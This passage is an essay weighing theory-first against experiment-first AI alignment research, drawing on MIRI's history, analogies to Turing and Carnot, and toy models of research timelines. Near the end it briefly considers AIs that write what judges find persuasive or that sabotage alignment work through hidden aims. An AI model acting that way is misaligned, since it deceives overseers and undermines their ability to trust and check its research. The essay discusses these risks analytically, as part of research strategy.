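Altair's model is the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked it out, because nothing in Archimedes' life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But people in Charles Babbage's time had that idea, and Altair thinks they could have found the theory without inventing the transistor. More recently, researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

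Even if the answers follow from what people already know, experiments may be the quickest way to find them. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit into a few sentences and determine everything that happens on the grid. Yet Richard Guy discovered the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves across the grid, while tracking how another pattern developed. Someone who knows a learning algorithm exactly can likewise learn a lot by running it.

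### A critic's reply

One reader, who doesn't work in AI safety, objected to Altair's essay mainly on the grounds that people remember successes selectively. They hear about the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and never about the rest, most of which will never have a practical use. Historians might be able to name 20 cases in which pure thought led to a great practical advance, but nobody has counted the attempts. The success rate would be 50% if people had tried 40 times, but 1% if they had tried 2,000 times.

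Another reader replied with a long list of successes, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The reader also pointed out that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that a low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that scientists had checked those ideas against experiments and discarded the ones that failed, whereas a theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that his theory is wrong.

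Altair thought this exaggerated his position. He had meant that he doesn't need to run code on current models, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After a little over three years he doesn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. His reply is a good answer to the charge that he doesn't care about evidence, but outsiders have very little to check until he has such a theory.

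The critic also suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalise. In the 1930s, Church and Turing defined it in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions, which was good evidence that they had found something real. Nobody has managed to formally define some other familiar ideas, such as consciousness, and anyone who compares agency with computation is assuming that agency isn't one of them. Agent foundations has several formal models of agents but no comparable result showing that they agree.

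The AI researcher Richard Ngo once made a similar point in reply to an argument about astronomy. The argument was that people who expected planets to follow simple rules were wrong to think orbits were circular, but were closer to the truth than people who expected no rule at all. Ngo replied that planets are easy to describe mathematically, and that expecting simple rules would be a poor way to find out what makes a start-up succeed. He has since changed his mind and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

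The objection that a theory of agents should explain something about humans and current models is harder to answer. People and language models behave like agents in some respects and not in others. The critic argues that researchers need to know which respects, and that this is exactly the kind of information Altair says he isn't short of. Altair told a different reader that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. When that reader asked to see some, someone else offered a loosely related finding, that training a model on data like that used in Solomonoff induction also makes it better at predicting text.

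Altair can reasonably put off experiments while he is still choosing his concepts. But he could test a definition of an agent on humans, thermostats and chess programs long before he had a complete theory. Absurd results in all three cases would be a bad sign for the definition.

### Turing, Carnot and the first reactor

Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, nine years before engineers finished ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. His paper addressed David Hilbert's famous question in logic of whether a fixed procedure could decide if any given statement is provable. To show that none could, Turing had to define what a procedure is, and he did so by analysing what a person can do with pencil and paper. Altair believes Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but that is doubtful given the paper's purpose and the fact that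 a "computer" in 1936 was usually a person who did calculations.

Turing had a precise question to answer, and he could tell that his definition was good enough because it answered the question. Most agent foundations researchers have no such question. Turing's theory did come before the first working programmable computer, but it's much less clear that engineers needed it to build one. Babbage designed a general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s, and Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without having read Turing.

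With steam engines, by contrast, practice came before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a practical engine in 1712. It wasted a lot of heat because it cooled and reheated its cylinder on every stroke, and in the 1760s James Watt greatly improved it by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. The general theory came later, in 1824, when Sadi Carnot asked how efficient any heat engine could be. He imagined an engine with no friction or leaks and argued that its maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. He wrongly thought heat was an indestructible fluid, but his conclusion still holds.

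Carnot's theory later helped engineers. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to abandon the ideal cycle, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its fuel's heat into work, far more than the steam engines of the time. A theorist can cite this as a success for theory, but a practice-first researcher can reply that Carnot probably would not have asked his question if people had not already been building engines for a century.

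Turing's work shows that theory can precede the machine, and Watt's shows that engineers can make progress without a theory. One example is enough to show that each is possible, but neither shows which order is faster, since nobody can rerun history with the order reversed. Watt could also build an engine that failed and try again, which people building a very capable AI may not be able to do.

Altair mentions a case with higher stakes. Nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try. But Enrico Fermi's team had first built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a reaction. They were measuring a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one neutron leads to a total of

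1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it.

The physicists could learn about a dangerous reaction from safe ones because they knew from theory what to measure and why the same number mattered on both sides of the threshold. If a theory of agents identified a similar quantity, developers could measure it in weak systems and predict when stronger ones would become dangerous. The precedent supports Altair's hopes for theory but not his lack of interest in experiments.

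### Ngo's test for an insight

Ngo has proposed a way to judge a research direction before it succeeds. He thinks hard scientific problems usually need a big insight, and that whoever has one should be able to explain it so that even listeners who doubt it easily see it would be important if true. For example, Einstein could say that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, and a sceptical physicist would still see that this would change a great deal.

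When Ngo applied this test to alignment, he found several interesting ideas but none that seemed strong enough to solve the hardest version of the problem. He thinks the forces that push an AI towards general intelligence also push it towards misalignment, so a researcher without a powerful insight is more likely to produce a plan with a flaw nobody can see than a plan that works. He asks people to say which part of their proposal solves the hard part of the problem. In Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge, he had spent a long time looking for an explanation of how to translate between an AI's concepts and ours. When he asked, Christiano mainly answered that the translation might turn out to be easy.

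Ngo admits that Turing machines may be the best counterexample to his test. Before Turing had used them to run an interesting algorithm or prove a theorem, a reasonable person might have seen only a complicated mess. The best precedent for agent foundations would therefore have failed the test early on. Agent foundations could also fail it today and still succeed later, but many hopeless projects could fail it too.

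Another reader objected that most great ideas began as mistakes that turned out to be useful, and look compelling mainly in hindsight. Ngo partly accepted this. He mainly wanted researchers to distinguish between having an insight that might solve alignment and having little idea what to do but liking one direction best. A different reader thought the test didn't suit alignment at all, because engineers got people into space by improving and combining many parts, without one special insight.

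The test is probably more useful for deciding how much to promise than for deciding what to study. Funders who rejected everything that failed it might have rejected Turing, but if they ignored it they would have trouble rejecting any proposal.

### MIRI's record

MIRI's work is the longest trial of theory-first alignment research, although it includes several different projects. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began in 2000 by trying to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, spent much of the next decade building communities of people who cared about risks from AI, and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

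Time pressure affected MIRI's plans early on. In its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive sooner than they had thought, partly because AI research was attracting more money and excitement. That year MIRI moved much of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering, and it kept most of that work private.

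MIRI's public theoretical work includes logical induction, the study of agents that trust their successors, and *Embedded Agency*. In 2020 it added infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which address AIXI's fixed boundary between an agent and its world. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something its surroundings could do, and each entry is the resulting world. Two people carrying a sofa can be a single agent in one table, while in another, one of them is the agent and the other is part of the surroundings. Researchers can then study how the agents in different tables are related without first deciding where one agent ends and another begins.

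In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed". He meant the programme that began in 2017, not agent foundations. That programme sought practical new foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights by which developers train neural networks. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

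By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had begun scaling back its research in late 2020 and had turned to governance and public communication in 2023. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, but MIRI said the team's members planned to continue the work independently.

Not everyone at MIRI thinks the theory was a failure. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), a sceptic asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. One employee replied that, in their personal view, the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. The same employee thought that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Outsiders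 can't easily check either opinion, since MIRI kept so much of its research private.

### Why MIRI didn't succeed

Soares left open why the 2017 programme had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the theory behind it might have been wrong, or the problem might be very hard.

Altair's critic would probably blame the method, particularly the lack of experiments, but the record only weakly supports this explanation. MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme with more engineering, while the more purely theoretical work produced ideas that other people use, though neither produced a way to align an AI.

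Another possibility is that too few people tried. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever worked on alignment in an original way, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who were so sure that something must be absolutely at rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never completed the theory.

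Suppose each original thinker has an independent 2% chance of a breakthrough in a decade. With 15 of them, the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so failure would be no surprise. With 200, it would be about 2%. But people who share the same mistaken assumptions don't have independent chances, so hiring another 185 who think alike would reduce the chance of failure by much less. MIRI was also small, spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

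Soares and Yudkowsky think MIRI failed because the problem is too hard. They believe people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment. If they are right, MIRI's failure is no argument for practical work, because practical researchers would face the same problem with the same limited intelligence.

All three explanations fit a decade in which a few people produced respected ideas but no usable method. Someone who already expected theory to fail will find some confirmation in this record, but it shouldn't change a neutral person's mind much. The record is better evidence about how quickly theory progresses, because MIRI's leaders had strong reasons to believe in their own research and still judged that it wouldn't be finished in time.

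### Ten years or five

In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much the best order of research depends on such estimates. Suppose theory takes 6 years and has a 40% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, researchers need 3 more years to adapt it to real systems, and this always works. Direct practical work takes 5 years and has a 25% chance of succeeding. The two chances are independent, and work finished after the deadline doesn't count.

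With ten years left, theory-first researchers have a 40% chance of finishing, in year 9. If the theory fails in year 6, they have only four years left, which isn't enough for direct work. Practice-first researchers have a 25% chance, and if they fail in year 5, it is too late to start on theory. If separate teams can do both at full speed, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 55%.

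If the field has to split a fixed number of people equally between direct work and theory, and halving the number of people doubles the time, direct work takes ten years and theory takes twelve.

| | 10 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first | 40% | 0% |
| Direct work first | 25% | 25% |
| Both at once, at full speed | 55% | 25% |
| Both at once, at half speed | 25% | 0% |

Somebody who doesn't know the deadline has to weight each column by how likely that deadline is. If p is the chance of having ten years rather than five, theory first succeeds with probability 0.4p and direct work first with probability 0.25, so theory first is better only if p is above 62.5%. Even with ten years for certain, theory first is worse if adaptation works less than 62.5% of the time, so doubts about adaptation matter as much as doubts about the deadline.

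The order matters less with more time. After 11 years, theory-first researchers could have tried both approaches, giving them a 55% total chance of success. Practice-first researchers would need 14 years to reach the same chance, because theory and adaptation together take longer than direct work.

The model also helps to explain MIRI's change of strategy. Extending the deadline from five years to ten raises theory's chance of success from zero to 40% but doesn't improve the chance for a single attempt at direct work. People who favour theory therefore have the most to gain from slowing AI down, and MIRI doubts that technical work will succeed unless governments give the field more time.

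Direct work can do some good even if it never becomes a complete solution. It can reduce harm from weaker systems or give theorists facts they need, but the model leaves out both benefits. The model also treats a project that finishes a week late as worthless, which is too harsh unless the deadline is a catastrophe.

### Research that extra people can't speed up

In the model, working on both at once does worst under the assumption that half as many people take twice as long. Soares thinks this assumption is wrong for much of theory. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of them into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people can work on these in parallel, but adding more people wouldn't speed them up. If AGI were 26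 years away, bringing it forward by two years would leave too little time to finish these pieces, however much of the divisible work people got done in exchange.

He expects research into how current systems behave to be fairly easy to divide, because many people can observe them at once. Finding the right concepts is harder to divide. In his reading of the history of science, one generation often builds a field around slightly wrong ideas, and the next learns enough from them to see the problem in a new way. A field that needs three such generations can't fit them into five years by hiring more people.

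This is a good reason to start theory early, even if practical work will eventually need far more people. Suppose the theory in the model takes six years whether the whole field works on it or only half. The other half can do three years' worth of direct work in that time. If the theory succeeds, everyone turns to adapting it and finishes in year 9. If it fails, everyone turns to direct work and completes the remaining two years' worth by year 8. The chance of success is 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%, the same as with two full teams.

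With five years left, the same plan fails because half the field completes only two and a half years' worth of direct work and the theory isn't finished. Work that nobody can speed up should start early if there is time to finish it, but people who are sure there isn't should do something else. Soares himself calls agent foundations badly neglected, but he is too pessimistic about it to want everyone working on it.

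He may also overestimate how long concepts take. The reader who counted the original thinkers points out that Einstein published special relativity and his theory of light quanta in a single year, and that such progress can be invisible until it is finished. But Einstein built on decades of work by other physicists, including Lorentz, so the ideas took longer than a year to develop.

Better ways of coordinating work could relax the limit a little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the people and computers available or the means of dividing and combining their work. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are one such means, since they let a project use more computing power at once. Such teams would help most with Soares's 900 divisible years. To shorten a 25-year piece, an AI would have to think faster.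 If 20 of those years were thinking and 5 were people absorbing the results, an AI that thought ten times as fast would cut the total to 7 years, but no AI could cut it below 5 unless people no longer had to absorb the results.

### Practical work that theory makes redundant

People who start both kinds of work at once risk wasting some of it. Shlegeris, who doubts that any current technique could align an arbitrarily capable system, says somebody might eventually invent a beautiful theory that solves every problem today's techniques address, as special cases of a more general problem. Research on those techniques would then be wasted, much as deep learning made a lot of older work on computer vision and language obsolete.

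His analogy also works against theorists. Deep learning spread because it did better in tests, and it replaced carefully reasoned methods as well as crude ones. A practical discovery could make a theory redundant in the same way.

Shlegeris still thinks the practical work is worth doing. Developers may only need to align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then take over the research. Techniques that can't solve the whole problem may also be part of a full solution. Many plans, for example, need some way to see what a network is doing. Researchers who work on today's techniques also learn how to run large projects, which they will probably need to do whatever the final solution is. He does worry that people go from saying a technique is useful to saying it might be enough.

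In the illustrative model, direct work is redundant only when the theory succeeds, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60%, direct work is all the field has, so it serves as insurance against the theory failing. It would not be worth doing if it took people whom theory needed, but if Soares is right that extra people can't speed theory up much, theory mostly doesn't need them.

### When AI writes the proofs

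AI systems can now write mathematical proofs, including proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If they get fast and reliable enough at this, theory may no longer be the slow part of alignment research.

How much this helps depends on what theorists spend their time on. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything people care about. Suppose a researcher defines a safe agent as one that never resists being switched off. Inert objects such as bricks meet that definition, so any theorem an AI proved about all safe agents would also apply to them. ARC's early version of the matching sampling principle had this kind of flaw. It allowed the explanation to simply state the answer, so even a correct proof of the conjecture would have been useless.

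Suppose researchers spend four of the model's six years of theory choosing definitions and two proving theorems. An AI that does the proofs ten times as fast shortens the theory stage only to 4.2 years. Three years of adaptation bring the total to 7.2 years, which still misses a five-year deadline.

But faster proofs might also help people choose definitions. Suppose those four years consist of trying eight definitions for six months each, with one month to think of each definition and five to work out what follows from it. If AI does the five months' work in half a month, all eight take a year. Theory then takes 1.2 years and adaptation takes three, 4.2 in total, so theory first has a 40% chance even with five years left. The time saved depends on how much of the search for concepts consists of working out consequences. Altair describes spending his day trying to formulate theorems as well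 as prove them, which suggests that a good deal of the search does, but not all. AI may speed up direct work too, as automated researchers did when they mitigated known alignment failures.

The remaining part of the work is hard to hand over to AIs because it is hard to check. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. People mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by reading it and thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. They can often at least tell that a human colleague is honestly trying. An AI might have learned to write what its judges find persuasive, and an AI with hidden aims might sabotage the work.

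Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 definitions, of which 10 are good, and a careful expert accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. She accepts 9 good definitions and 198 bad ones, so about 4% of those she accepts are good, up from 1% of the original proposals. A later test would still have to reject the 198 bad ones. A human judge of new concepts might well accept more than 20% of the bad ones, and even a 20% rate would make a proof checker useless to mathematicians.

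Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first. AIs could then run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise other AIs, how training generalises and how to detect scheming, and people could use the results to check conceptual work. For research done by AIs, this puts experiments before theory, even if some of the conceptual work later proves essential. Human theorists could still work on definitions in the meantime, and those who have tried and discarded many of their own may be the best available judges of definitions an AI proposes.
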